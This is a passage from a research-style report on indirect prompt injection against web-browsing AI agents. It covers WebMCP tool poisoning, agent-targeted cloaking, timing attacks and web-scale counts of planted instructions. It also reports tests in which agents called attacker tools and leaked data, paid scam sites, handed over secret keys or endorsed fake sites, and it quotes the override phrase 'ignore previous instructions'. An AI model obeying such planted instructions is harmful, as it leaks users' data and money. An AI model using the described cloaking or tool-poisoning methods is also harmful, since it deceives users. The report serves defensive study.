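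### Tool descriptions in WebMCP

WebMCP lets developers address agents deliberately. A shop can declare a tool for adding products to the basket, describe it in a sentence and list the inputs it needs, such as a product number and a quantity. An agent buying a kettle then doesn't have to find the "buy" button and work out what it does. In the Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft specification, *WebMCP*, these tools are JavaScript functions with descriptions in ordinary language.

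Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026) explains that developers can register a tool in a script or by adding attributes to an existing form. The browser keeps a list of these tools that the agent can read. When the agent chooses one, the browser runs it in the page, where the tool can use the customer's signed-in session.

WebMCP is still experimental. In September, Nabors (2026) reported in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* that it was available in ChatGPT's built-in browser and in a public trial in Chrome, but that the specification was not a W3C standard. By December, Microsoft was offering it for testing in Edge.

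Tool descriptions do not appear on the rendered page. *MCP-38* (2026) catalogues threats to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the wider system for connecting AI models to tools. It explains that human reviewers miss instructions in tool descriptions because interfaces don't show them. Developers can inspect WebMCP tools in Edge's developer panel, but a customer or a content moderator has no reason to open it.

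Tool descriptions also resemble instructions by design, because the agent needs to know when to use each tool. A sentence telling the agent to check the stock before placing an order would be suspicious in an image's alternative text but is normal in a tool description. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) tested MCP tools outside the browser and found that scanning descriptions for suspicious patterns stopped fewer than half of the attack scenarios.

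Some misuse requires no hostile text. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025) gives the example of a clothing shop whose search tool takes a size and a price. The shop could add age, pregnancy and location as inputs. An agent that knows these details about its user might fill them in, and the shop would learn them without asking the user.

People other than the site's developers can also declare tools. By default, the advertisement on the kettle page cannot register any, because it sits in a frame from another site. But a script that the shop loads directly into its page, for advertising or statistics, runs with the page's own rights and can add or replace tools. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested what could happen if an attacker took over such a script. The study simulated four tasks, including an online checkout, with GPT-5.4,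 Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

In one condition, the description of the attacker's tool presented it as a required step. The three models called it and sent it task data in 78, 38 and 62 percent of runs. They still completed the user's task in 81 percent of runs overall, so the user would often have noticed nothing. In a separate comparison, no model used the tool when it had a neutral description and no labels. When the researchers added only a label marking it as read-only, GPT-5.4 used it in 60 percent of runs and the other two models used it in every run.

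An attacker who controls a script in a page may be able to steal more information when the customer uses an AI agent. The script can already read what the customer types and change what the page shows, but the same-origin policy, the browser rule that stops one website from reading or controlling another site's content, keeps it away from the customer's other sites. An agent may carry information from those sites or from the customer's earlier requests, and a false tool can lead it to disclose that information. The experiment showed this extra risk on simulated pages and did not measure how often attackers take over such scripts.

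The result for the read-only label also matters for a common safeguard, asking the user to confirm actions. Google (2026) recommends this safeguard in its guidance for agent builders and advises them to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or labels clearly state otherwise. But the attacker writes the labels on a hostile page, so an agent that skips confirmation for any tool marked read-only lets the attacker decide whether the user is asked.

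*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* recommends storing a fingerprint of each tool's description when the agent first sees it and raising an alert if it changes. This would catch a tool that becomes malicious after approval, but not one that was malicious from the start. It would also raise many false alarms on the web because, according to Microsoft's documentation, a page can change its tools as its content changes.

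Tools can also return text that the site's developers did not write. If the shop offers a tool that fetches reviews, the planted kettle review reaches the agent through it. For such cases, Google (2026) tells site developers to add a label called `untrustedContentHint`, which marks the text as coming from outsiders. The label covers everything the tool returns, so a tool that mixed the seller's description with customers' reviews would mark both as untrusted. A shop that wants agents to distinguish the description from the reviews would have to provide them through separate tools.

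## Can a site show agents a page that people and scanners do not see?

The carriers described so far sit in a page that the server sends to every visitor, including scanners. But a server can send different content to different kinds of visitors, which is called cloaking. An attacker who ran the shop's server could send the ordinary product page to customers, moderators and scanners, and send AI agents a copy with an added instruction.

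Spammers first used cloaking against search engines, showing the engine's crawler one page and people another. Anyone who clicked on the search result could see that something was wrong. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) points out that an agent's user doesn't get that chance, because the user sees only the agent's answer, not the page.

### The parallel-poisoned web

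*A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes how an attacker could use cloaking against agents to create a "parallel-poisoned web". The attacker controls a web server and knows which technical traits distinguish agents from people. On each visit, the server checks the User-Agent header, where a browser or bot identifies itself, and whether the network address belongs to a data centre. A script on the page can also look for traces of automation software. If the signs clearly indicate an agent, the server sends the hostile page. All other visitors, including any it can't classify, get a harmless page.

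Zychlinski tested this on an internal website of documentation for programmers. The site showed people the documentation, but showed agents a page that asked them to prove their identity with a secret key stored on the user's computer. It then gave the agents the documentation, so the user would still get the expected answer. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro in turn. The attack succeeded in all cases, but the paper does not state the number of attempts. The test shows that these agents would give a key to a page that asked for it. Zychlinski argued from earlier work, without testing it, that websites can reliably recognise agents in general and that the attack would escape security crawlers.

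A cloaked page can mislead an agent without containing any instructions. *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes a staged demonstration in which the security company SPLX invented five job candidates and gave AI crawlers an inflated CV for one of them. Atlas scored that candidate 88 out of 100 and ranked her first. With the CV that people saw, she scored 26 and came last, while the other four scores stayed the same. This was a single comparison. Users may not catch the trick, because, as an SPLX engineer told CyberScoop for *OpenAI’s Atlas browser — and others — can be tricked by manipulated web content*, a user who follows the link finds a normal page and may assume that the model made a mistake.

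### How reliably can a site recognise an agent?

Some agents identify themselves by name. ChatGPT, for example, normally gives the name ChatGPT-User when it fetches a page for a user, so a cloaking server needs only one rule to recognize it. Agents that work inside a real browser are harder to detect. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls*, a website cannot distinguish Atlas's agent from a person using Chrome. SPLX's server nevertheless recognized Atlas by its declared name, possibly because Atlas fetches some pages through OpenAI's named fetcher and opens others in the user's browser.

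*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a site can detect even browser-based agents if it examines their traits closely enough. The researchers sent six agents to test sites and recorded their network addresses, how they opened encrypted connections, their headers and their browser settings. Together, these traits distinguished every agent from people and from the other agents. Stealth modes often made agents easier to detect because the altered settings contradicted one another. However, the human traffic came from only two of the researchers' own machines, so it was far less varied than traffic to a real site.

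*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven agents with 56 students who used their own computers. All of them booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum on a test site. A classifier that used only browser traits reached an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 would mean no errors. It mainly confused Atlas, Claude and the open-source agent Browser Use with one another, which would hardly matter to an attacker targeting agents in general. With typing, scrolling and mouse movements, the score rose to 0.999. For instance, several agents pasted whole sentences or jumped straight to a position on the page, and those that typed did so with far more even timing than people. Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught only one of the seven agents.

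These results cover particular versions of a few agents, and developers can change how their agents type. A site can also observe behaviour only after the first page has arrived, so a site that relies on it must change the page later or wait for the next request. But an attacker doesn't need to recognise agents perfectly. If the server mistakes a customer for an agent and CSS hides the added instruction, the customer sees nothing unusual.

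### Cloaking on the live web

Since 28 July 2026, the magazine Time has served AI agents a separate version of its pages that contains advertisements. Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* describes the advertisements as questions and answers about a brand, which the advertisers hope will influence what AI systems tell people. For *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In*, Schmalbach (2026) requested the same article under different client names. The request made as Chrome returned 303,235 bytes of HTML, and the request made as ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler, returned 13,409 bytes of Markdown. The ClaudeBot version of a page listing the year's best inventions also included material supplied by Ally Bank that was not in the version for people.

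In *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, Lane (2026) found that the advertiser's text made up 41 to 70 percent of what the crawler received on pages with advertisements. Perplexity, which licenses Time's articles, called the advertisements deceptive. Time's chief operating officer, Mark Howard, rejects this in The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026). Each advertisement carries a "sponsored content" label, but the label is at the top of a long block, and Lane points out that a system that stores pages in pieces may keep the middle of the advertisement without it. Even if the model reads the label, Fast Company Middle East notes that no settled standard requires it to tell the user.

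A hostile site could deliver instructions to agents with the same kind of server rule that Time uses for its advertisements, which do not try to take over an agent. To measure how common such rules are, Chen and colleagues compared what 4,705 popular sites sent to an ordinary browser and to visitors that differed only in the name they declared. The visitor named ChatGPT-User received the same page as the browser on 74 percent of sites, an altered page on 5 percent and a refusal on 21 percent. Most alterations had little to do with AI, since an invented bot with no known owner also received altered pages on 2.9 percent of sites.

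The researchers then read the added text themselves. Only four sites addressed AI systems in text that browsers did not receive. Three offered technical documentation, and the fourth was a news publisher whose pages matched the reports about Time. None of the four carried out the kind of attack that Zychlinski described.

The study is good evidence that popular sites rarely do this, but weak evidence about criminals, whose sites are seldom among the most popular. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed instructions to AI on roughly one host in 87,000. If malicious cloaking were equally rare, the study's 4,705 sites would most likely include no cases.

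### Content that arrives or changes after the check

A site that sends everyone the same files can still hide an instruction from a scanner by controlling when it appears. In the scam advertisement found by Unit 42, scripts decoded some of the text only after a delay, when an initial scan would probably have finished. A scanner that reads only the HTML never gets such text in readable form. A scanner that opens the page in a browser gets it only by waiting long enough, and a script can also hold the text back until a click or scroll that the scanner never makes.

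A scanner that waits 30 seconds on each page needs nearly a year of browser time to check a million pages, although a large operator can divide that among many machines. Agents spend much longer on a site. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, most tasks took up to three minutes, and one agent needed as long as ten to book a flight. An instruction that appears after one minute would miss a 30-second scan and still reach many of these agents.

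A related problem arises within each step of an agent's work. The model receives a view of the page, takes some time to choose an action, and acts on a page that may have changed in the meantime. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of change that an attacker can exploit:

- **Layout:** a different button moves to the place where the agent is about to click.
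- **Data:** the button stays where it was, but a value such as the price changes.
- **Expiry:** a one-time code or countdown runs out, so the next step is no longer valid although the page looks the same.

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a kettle if it costs less than £40. The agent reads £35, but the price rises to £45 before the agent presses "buy". An honest shop could cause this by updating its prices at the wrong moment. An agent that clicks on screen coordinates can also click the wrong element if the layout changes. An agent that uses an element's reference code avoids some of these errors, but the code doesn't guarantee that the button still does the same thing.

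The natural defence is for the agent's software to reread the button, the price and the destination just before the click and compare them with the values the model based its decision on. An ordinary program should do this, because asking the model again would take longer and leave another gap in which the page could change. The program also has to know which values matter, because comparing the whole page would stop the purchase whenever an advertisement changed, while comparing too little could miss a new delivery charge.

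Even after a fast check, the price can change before the shop's server processes the order. The shop can prevent this by accepting the order only at the price the agent saw. A dishonest shop won't, so the user also needs a limit that the page cannot change, such as a maximum amount on the payment card.

### Text that people see and agents don't

A site can also show people content that agents do not see. For example, a fraudulent page may display an image that warns a person their computer is infected and gives a telephone number to call. An agent that reads plain text would miss the warning, as would one that reads the accessibility tree if the image has harmless alternative text. If the user asks whether the page is safe, the agent may describe the harmless text around the image and say the page is safe.

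Text drawn on a canvas has the same effect. A website can also use fonts, which is less obvious. A font assigns a shape to each character code, and a website can supply its own font. If that font assigns the wrong shapes, a string that is meaningless in the document can appear on the screen as a readable sentence. The agent would receive the meaningless string and might ignore it.

A screenshot includes all three kinds of text, though small print may be unreadable. Agents that normally use text could take a screenshot before they judge a page's safety, but the model would have an extra image to process. This doesn't help if the server has cloaked the page. Phishing sites already send harmless pages to suspected security crawlers, and a site that mistakes an agent for a crawler would send it a harmless page too, so the screenshot would show only that page.

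### Comparing what different visitors receive

Cloaking shows different visitors different copies of a page, so the obvious test is to request the page as several kinds of visitor and compare the results. But pages also change for ordinary reasons, such as when headlines rotate or shops test two versions of an offer. When Chen and colleagues simply compared the texts, they found differences between two ordinary browser visits on 7.2 percent of sites, nearly as many as between a browser and a declared AI agent.

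They therefore measured how much a page varied on its own. They requested it as a browser before and after the agent's visit and calculated

*change = min(d(A, B₁), d(A, B₂)) − d(B₁, B₂)*

where A is the agent's copy and B₁ and B₂ are the browser's copies. The distance d is the share of five-word sequences found in only one of two texts, out of all the sequences in either. If the browser's copies differ from each other by 0.10, and the agent's copy differs from the closer one by 0.12, the change is 0.02, below the study's threshold of 0.05.

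One added sentence barely affects this score on a long page, so the researchers also counted words in sentences that neither browser copy contained. They used a third browser visit, at a random point in the sequence, to set thresholds that flagged fewer than 1 percent of sites by mistake. On test pages with planted changes, the method found 97 percent.

The full test made 18 requests and took about a minute per page, with pauses to avoid burdening the site. Covering 19,678 pages took about two hours on one machine. That is practical for a periodic audit but slow for an agent with a user waiting. The researchers recommend that AI search services use a simpler version, which fetches the page once more as a browser and flags any text found only in the agent's copy. Their method compares only text, so it misses changes to images. It would also be hard to use on pages behind a login, because a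 second visitor has no access to the customer's account or basket.

Comparisons can also mislead if the tester's software differs from the agent it imitates. Lane first concluded that Time blocked several AI agents, including ChatGPT-User. When Lane sent requests under the same agent names from a different program, Time's server returned the Markdown pages with advertisements. The server's bot protection had probably blocked the first program because of how it opened encrypted connections. Schmalbach reported a similar block for two OpenAI agents, which may have had the same cause. Lane now recommends repeating every comparison with a second, unrelated program.

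A site can also show its hostile page only to requests from an AI company's own network addresses. Outsiders cannot send requests from those addresses, so only the company can fully compare what its agent receives with what other visitors receive. An outsider's imitation of the agent can get different results. Anthropic's real fetcher received 77 percent of the sampled pages that sites had refused to serve to Chen and colleagues' imitation of it.

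Zychlinski suggests that agents could instead vary their browser settings to look like ordinary visitors. Fayolle and colleagues' results for stealth modes suggest this is unreliable. It also conflicts with Chen and colleagues' proposal that agents prove their identity with signed requests. Signatures would help honest agents get past sites that refuse impostors, but they would also let a hostile site reliably identify those agents and send them the page it hides from people and scanners.

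### What a public crawl misses

Researchers often study the web by searching a public crawl, a large collection of pages saved by one crawler. It contains what each site chose to send that crawler on that day. Common Crawl, the best-known public crawl, identifies its crawler to sites as CCBot. When Chen and colleagues sent requests under that name, 25 percent of popular sites refused them and 4 percent sent an altered page. Online shops refused AI training crawlers about twice as often as software and documentation sites did, so a crawl may under-represent pages like the kettle's. The real CCBot may reach more sites than this imitation, as Anthropic's fetcher did.

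How Time's server responds can depend on the date and the visitor. In August, it refused Lane's request under Common Crawl's name. By October, the news publisher in the study by Chen and colleagues was sending its advertising page to every AI name they tried, including Common Crawl's CCBot. A search of one month's crawl could therefore find the advertisements, while the same search of a crawl from a few months earlier would not.

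Counts from crawled pages, including those by Khodayari and colleagues, are a reasonable guide to instructions that site owners publish openly. Chen and colleagues found wording typical of text aimed at AI on 77 sites, and 76 of them sent the same text to browsers. Crawl counts are only a minimum for instructions of every kind, and the missing cases will tend to come from attackers who identify their visitors and hide the instructions from crawlers.

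## Who writes instructions to AI into web pages, and how often?

Most of the instructions to AI that researchers have found on public web pages come from the people who run the sites. Such instructions are rare, appearing on about eight pages in every million in the largest count. The writers include criminals, bloggers who object to AI companies copying their work, businesses that want better recommendations from AI, and employers trying to catch applicants who use a chatbot.

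### The largest count

Khodayari and colleagues published this count in April 2026. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 collection, for 3,963 phrases that they had taken from research papers and published attacks and varied with synonyms. Two reviewers then checked the matches. They grouped near-identical matches to judge them together, opened typical pages in a browser, and read the unresolved cases individually. Outside HTTP headers, a match counted only if it worked as an instruction to a model.

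This left 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages. The researchers also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that index internet-connected servers, which raised the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The larger total is useful for describing the instructions but not for estimating how common they are, because the team retrieved only matching pages from those two services.

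Much of the text is copied. The researchers sorted it into 363 templates, each a wording that varies only in details such as a number or a name, and 54 of these cover 95 percent of cases. The most common template, an instruction to return random numbers, appears 3,504 times. Another, an instruction to repeat one fixed string indefinitely, appears on 1,018 hosts, half of all hosts in the combined data. The header name `X-LLM` appears on 1,017 hosts. The two groups are probably the same servers, and a single hosting company or piece of software may have configured them all. By contrast, 1,463 pages with requests for a story are on just two hosts.

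Of the instructions found, 99 percent were meant to replace the model's current task. The search method explains some of this uniformity, because the team searched largely for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", which more polite requests would seldom contain.

### Site owners, advertisers and commenters

Site operators wrote 78 percent of the instructions in the combined data. Another 20 percent were in material that outsiders publish through a platform, such as job advertisements and marketplace listings. Comments and other user contributions accounted for 1.4 percent.

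These shares count instructions, and an operator can add one to every page of a site by setting a single header. Users account for a larger share when hosts are counted instead. In the Common Crawl data, operators' instructions appeared on 179 hosts, users' instructions on 81, and platform listings with instructions on 25. Users wrote less than 2 percent of the instructions in that data, but their instructions appeared on 28 percent of the affected hosts. The share of hosts is more useful for the kettle shop because it controls its own headers but not what customers write.

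Instructions to AI were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites than on smaller ones. Rates were higher for job listings, shopping, web hosting and phone services, even among some of the popular sites.

### What the instructions ask for

The researchers grouped the instructions by meaning and assigned aims to each group by hand. One instruction can have several aims, so the numbers in the table add up to more than the totals.

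| Aim | Instructions | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | 1,864 | output random numbers or endless repetition |
| Protecting content | 4,093 | 1,795 | do not copy this text or train on it |
| Detecting bots | 3,096 | 245 | include a particular word in the answer |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | drop the current task and do something else |
| Promotion | 1,521 | 139 | praise a product, cite a page, favour a job candidate |
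| Exfiltration (data theft) | 13 | 10 | reveal the developer's instructions or secret keys |

Nine of the 13 exfiltration attempts targeted the developer's instructions to the model, and four targeted secrets. Another 157 instructions, which the researchers counted as disruption, contained commands such as deleting files or database tables. A model that only summarises pages can't run such commands, but an agent with command-line access might.

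Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive, which is doubtful for many of the cases. In one example, a page's author asks for random numbers and then declares that any company training a model on the site gives up its intellectual property. The author is protesting against scraping, the mass copying of pages by software. The researchers found that crawlers and scrapers were the main targets in the collection. But an agent working for an ordinary user can read the same page, and if it obeys, the user gets a useless answer whatever the author intended.

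### Carriers, visibility and age

HTTP headers carried 51 percent of the instructions in the combined data and about 45 percent of those from Common Crawl alone. Ordinary page elements carried 30 percent, structured data 13 percent, and comments in code 4 percent, about half of them HTML comments. The researchers list only one instruction in an image tag, in its alternative text.

A large share of the instructions are in headers, which the usual page views leave out, so the full count is less relevant to most agents. Excluding headers leaves 7,500 instructions, and 403 hosts have an instruction in the page itself.

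About 87 percent of the instructions were not visible to people. About 70 percent of all instructions were in places that browsers never display, such as headers and structured data, where even an honest note to AI would be invisible. The 87 percent figure therefore does not show that most of the writers were hiding something.

Instructions in ordinary page elements are more informative, because whoever wrote them could have left them visible. In January 2026, the team reopened the pages with such instructions and found 2,703 hidden, 236 visible and 1,583 gone. Another 86 were on pages that would not load. Of the instructions the team found still present, 92 percent were hidden. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because the test counted pale but readable text as hidden. It also counted text outside the browser window as hidden, which may include text that a reader would reach by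 scrolling.

To find out how long instructions stay online, the researchers looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. An instruction was already present in 93 percent of the copies from three months earlier, 77 percent from six months and 66 percent from a year. This method favours long-lived text, because an instruction added in spring and deleted in summer could not appear in an October crawl. Turnover was much higher in the January check, which followed instructions forwards in time. About a third of those in page elements had disappeared within a few months, for example because a job advertisement had expired or a form had changed.

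### Defensive uses

For decades, site owners have used a file called `robots.txt` to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. Compliance is voluntary, and AI crawlers do not always follow the file. Some owners now also write their requests in the page itself. In the collection by Khodayari and colleagues, requests to leave personal information alone appeared on 1,501 hosts. Copyright notices were about as numerous but appeared on only 357 hosts, which suggests that larger publishers posted many of them.

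Other site owners want to know whether they are dealing with a machine. For example, an employer can add a line to a job advertisement telling any AI that writes an application to start with a certain phrase. A person would ignore the line or never see it, so the phrase reveals an automated application. The researchers found 2,499 tests of this general kind in application forms, forums, support chats and sign-up pages.

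They also found 598 honeypots, traps that a normal visitor has no reason to touch. One contained instructions for the reader to request a particular page and send its model name and the answer to an addition problem. A simple crawler wouldn't work out the sum, so a correct answer suggests that a language model read the text and acted on it. A scanner could easily mistake this trap for data theft, because it includes instructions for an agent to send information to an outside address.

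Google searched Common Crawl for similar phrases and found both gentler and harsher defences. Some authors asked AI assistants to add relevant context when summarising the page. One tried to lure AI readers to a second page that sends endless text, presumably to waste their time and computing power.

Security researchers also write instructions to AI into web pages. Unit 42's report on planted instructions opens with a notice telling AI agents to treat the page as educational, ignore the commands it describes, and leave the listed links and the text in its images alone. The notice is visible and protects the reader, but an agent that followed it merely because it was addressed to AI would probably also follow a hostile notice written in the same style.

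### Promotion

Promotional instructions are closer to advertising fraud than to hacking. Khodayari and colleagues found 1,040 instructions meant to promote content or products, and 502 demands for positive reviews. Another 542 instructions were for models to cite a page as the authority on its subject, but all except one came from a single host. Only 48 were meant to promote a job candidate.

Résumés contain instructions to AI more than a thousand times as often as web pages do. Mohan Zhang and co-authors examined 196,682 real résumés and found hidden instructions in about 1 percent, Search Engine Journal reported in August 2026. Applicants have good reason to expect that an AI will screen their résumé and that a higher score will help them, whereas the owner of an ordinary web page seldom knows which AI systems will read it or what they will do with it.

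Companies also plant promotional text outside the page content. According to Search Engine Journal, Microsoft found 31 companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons. Such a button opens an AI assistant with a request already filled in, so the assistant receives the instruction as if the user had typed it. The instruction is in the button's link, so a search of the page text could easily miss it.

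### What Google and the security companies found

Google's sweep, also published in April 2026, is a partial check on the count by Khodayari and colleagues. It used the same public crawl and similar search phrases, but Google's Gemini model sorted the matches before people reviewed them. Most of the matches came from research papers, blog posts and security articles that discussed the attack. The genuine instructions were mostly pranks, guidance for AI summaries, and attempts to promote something or keep AI away. Google found only a few attempts at data theft, all fairly crude, and little sign that attackers had adopted the better methods researchers published in 2025.

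Google also repeated the scan on several versions of the crawl and found 32 percent more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated. But it gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be, for example, from 25 cases to 33. Google also said the malicious cases were mostly experiments and pranks by individual site owners. The increase is a reason to repeat the count, but it is weak evidence that criminals are taking up the technique.

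Unit 42's findings are more alarming. In 14.2 percent of the cases in its telemetry, the text was meant to destroy data, and in 9.5 percent it was meant to get past AI content moderation. In the largest group, 28.6 percent, it was meant only to produce irrelevant output. Unit 42 published these percentages without the total number of cases. It graded severity by what the text asked for, regardless of whether it could work, so a site that told AI readers to delete their database got the top grade, "critical".

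The two data sets also differ in the share of instructions that were visible. Unit 42 found 37.8 percent in plain view, while Khodayari and colleagues found 8 percent among the instructions they could check in page elements. The reason is unclear because Unit 42 does not explain how its systems selected pages. Unit 42 may have collected a different mix of sites, and Khodayari and colleagues' broad test for hidden text would widen the gap.

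One of the clearest criminal cases is a scam advertisement for military glasses, which Unit 42 first reported in December 2025. The page had a fake discount and invented customer comments, and the scammers had labelled their methods for hiding the instructions to AI in its code. Their motive was obvious, because approval from an AI advertisement checker would have let them reach buyers. Another page in Unit 42's report imitated a betting company and contained instructions for AI systems to recommend it as the only trusted source.

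Motives are less clear in the ten cases that Forcepoint's Mayur Sewani attributes to attackers in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. One blog includes a request for AI systems to credit its author by name and repeat the word "cows". Another case has instructions to provide an API key (a password that programs use) but not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the answer in a hacking puzzle. The author may have wanted to stop players from cheating. Sewani describes a third case as traffic hijacking, although the hidden text sends users to the site they are already on. Its wording closely matches a template that Khodayari and colleagues found 1,262 times on a single host, so it may be the same site.

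Sewani takes the repeated wording on different sites as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found much more repetition but no evidence of coordination. Copying explains the repetition at least as well, since the most common phrases are well known and anyone can paste one into a page.

### The payment campaigns

The best evidence of organised criminals comes from Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026. Its researchers found a website with fake documentation for a Python programming library. The site was full of search terms that a programmer, or an agent helping one, might use when an installation fails. The attacker used hidden text and structured data to claim that fixing an error required a three-dollar developer licence. The agent could pay by card or send cryptocurrency to the attacker's wallet, and the site would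 then produce a fake key. The visible page asked people for the same payment.

The price was low enough to look like a routine expense. The person behind the site also had ten repositories on GitHub, a code-sharing service, that linked to similar sites on subjects such as restaurant bookings and visas. This looks much more like a business than the pranks in Common Crawl do.

Zscaler gave a test agent a payment tool that had no spending limit and moved no real money, and tried it with 26 models. Four paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test shows the trap could work on some models in a permissive setup, but not that it had worked on anyone's agent outside the laboratory.

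In the other campaign, a website imitating DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, contained hidden text instructing AI systems to rank it as the official site. None of the 26 models accepted the fake site when they also received the real site's address. Without that address, GPT-5.4 called the fake site legitimate in one test, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in another where it saw only the fake page.

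The companies' case lists overlap, so adding them together would count some sites twice. A site offering running shoes appears in both Unit 42's report and Zscaler's, and a page with instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal appears in both Unit 42's and Sewani's.

Palo Alto Networks, Forcepoint and Zscaler sell products that they say protect against these attacks, and Google sells security services as well as AI. Khodayari and colleagues are university, institute and independent researchers. The commercial reports contain real pages that others can check, but the companies benefit if readers see any odd hidden text as an attack, so their examples are better evidence of what attackers try than of how often they try it.

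### Newer counts and the search for a confirmed loss

*Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) gives a newer count, published in October. The study, by a company that sells security for AI agents, covers 217 million responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September collection. It found 7,959 sites that sent a header meant for AI. On 7,271 of them, the header only pointed to another resource, usually `llms.txt`, a proposed file that gives language models a short map of a site. Only 30 sites tried to give the model orders, and 22 of those orders were pranks.

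Instructions of this kind are also rare in `llms.txt` files. Andrews's company read the files of 113,457 sites and found two attempts. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* examined 584,107 files and found "a few". These newer counts cover different parts of the web from the study by Khodayari and colleagues, so they cannot show whether the practice has grown, but they suggest that site owners who write for AI mostly want to help it find things.

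None of the reports from Google, Unit 42, Forcepoint and Zscaler documents a person or company that lost money because an agent obeyed a web page. The wallet in the fake licence scheme had received payments, but they were larger than the site asked for, and Zscaler thinks they may come from earlier schemes. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) includes an AI-generated summary stating that the campaigns caused "financial losses", but Zscaler's findings do not support that.

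TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported in August 2026 that agents inside real companies had installed code named in websites' own `llms.txt` files. Researchers found 120 domains with references that nobody had claimed, so a criminal could claim one and supply malware under that name. The site owner's instruction would then be honest but out of date, so a search for hostile wording would not find it.

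Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported that criminals were developing tools to target agents through instructions in web pages, though a tool under development is not evidence of a successful theft. The lack of confirmed losses is only weak reassurance, because a crawl records the instructions on a page, and evidence of a loss would be in an agent's logs or a victim's bank statement.

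### What public crawls miss

Common Crawl does not log in to websites, and it skips those whose owners ask crawlers to stay away. Its collection therefore lacks most social media, private messages, customer accounts and company workspaces. Strangers can use these places to write to a particular person, whose agent may have access to valuable data there. Google notes that people have already observed planted instructions on social media, but it has left them for a separate study. Crawls also miss pages that a server shows only to agents.

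The search methods leave further gaps. Khodayari and colleagues searched text, so they could not find instructions drawn inside images, which an agent that uses screenshots might read. They also expect to have missed instructions in languages other than English and encoded or otherwise disguised text. Unit 42 found commands repeated in several languages in 2.1 percent of its cases.

The largest gap may be subtly worded instructions. The planted review on the kettle page doesn't mention previous instructions or claim special authority, and it isn't hidden. A researcher could search a saved copy of the page for all 3,963 phrases without finding a match.

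## How often do agents follow such instructions?

Agents follow planted instructions in under 1 percent to over 95 percent of cases, depending on the test. Most tests report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the planted instruction. The lowest rates come from tests that copy instructions unchanged from real web pages, and the highest come from tests in which an attacker rewrites the instruction after each failure and tries again.

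### Instructions copied from real pages

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the instructions they found on the web work. They drew 100 different instructions at random, each with its page, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Every model received each page in four forms: plain text, HTML, the raw response, and a Playwright snapshot of the accessibility tree. The researchers read all 5,200 answers and counted those in which the model followed the instruction.

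| Form of the page | Model followed the instruction | Run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Models followed the instruction in only 81 runs altogether. The three smallest models did so in 8 percent of their plain-text runs, compared with 2.4 to 3.4 percent for the groups of larger models.

The researchers attribute the higher plain-text rate to the conversion removing HTML markup, which lets a model see that an instruction sits in a comment or a hidden block. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate that effect. Plain text is also much shorter than HTML, so the instruction makes up a larger share of what the model reads, which could raise the rate too.

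Another, less reassuring reason for the low HTML rate is that some pages were too long for some models, so those runs failed before the model could follow any injected instructions. Excluding failed runs raises the HTML rate only from 1.1 to about 1.4 percent, but the true effect may be larger, because the small models that followed the instructions most readily also handled long inputs worst. Failures can't explain the whole gap, because snapshots rarely failed and still had a rate of 1.1 percent.

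Some of the instructions, such as commands to delete a database, had little chance of succeeding in this test. An instruction in a header could succeed only in the raw response and would count as unsuccessful in the other three forms. The experiment therefore measures how today's planted text affects summaries, and an agent with tools could do better or worse.

### Hidden instructions written for a test

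Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, found much higher rates with pages they had made. They created 141 simple pages, such as product listings and news articles, and hid an instruction in a copy of each, using one of eight hiding places. Two models received the HTML and the visible text and wrote a one-paragraph summary. Llama 4 Scout followed the instruction on 41 of 140 altered pages (29.3 percent) and Gemma 9B on 22 (15.7 percent).

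All of these successes came from four hiding places: the page's description tag, HTML comments, transparent text and hidden scripts. Neither model followed an instruction in alternative text, an accessibility label, an encoded attribute or a block with `display: none`. The sample, an average of 17 or 18 pages per hiding place and only two models, is too small to show that alternative text is safe, but the paper's warning about labels and alternative text goes further than its results.

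In the paper's example, the instruction was to write the summary in the style of a pirate. A model can do that and still give the user a summary, so it has little reason to refuse. Many of the instructions in the larger experiment told the model to abandon the summary. This difference and the simpler pages probably explain much of the gap between the two studies.

### How Chen and colleagues built BrowseSafe++

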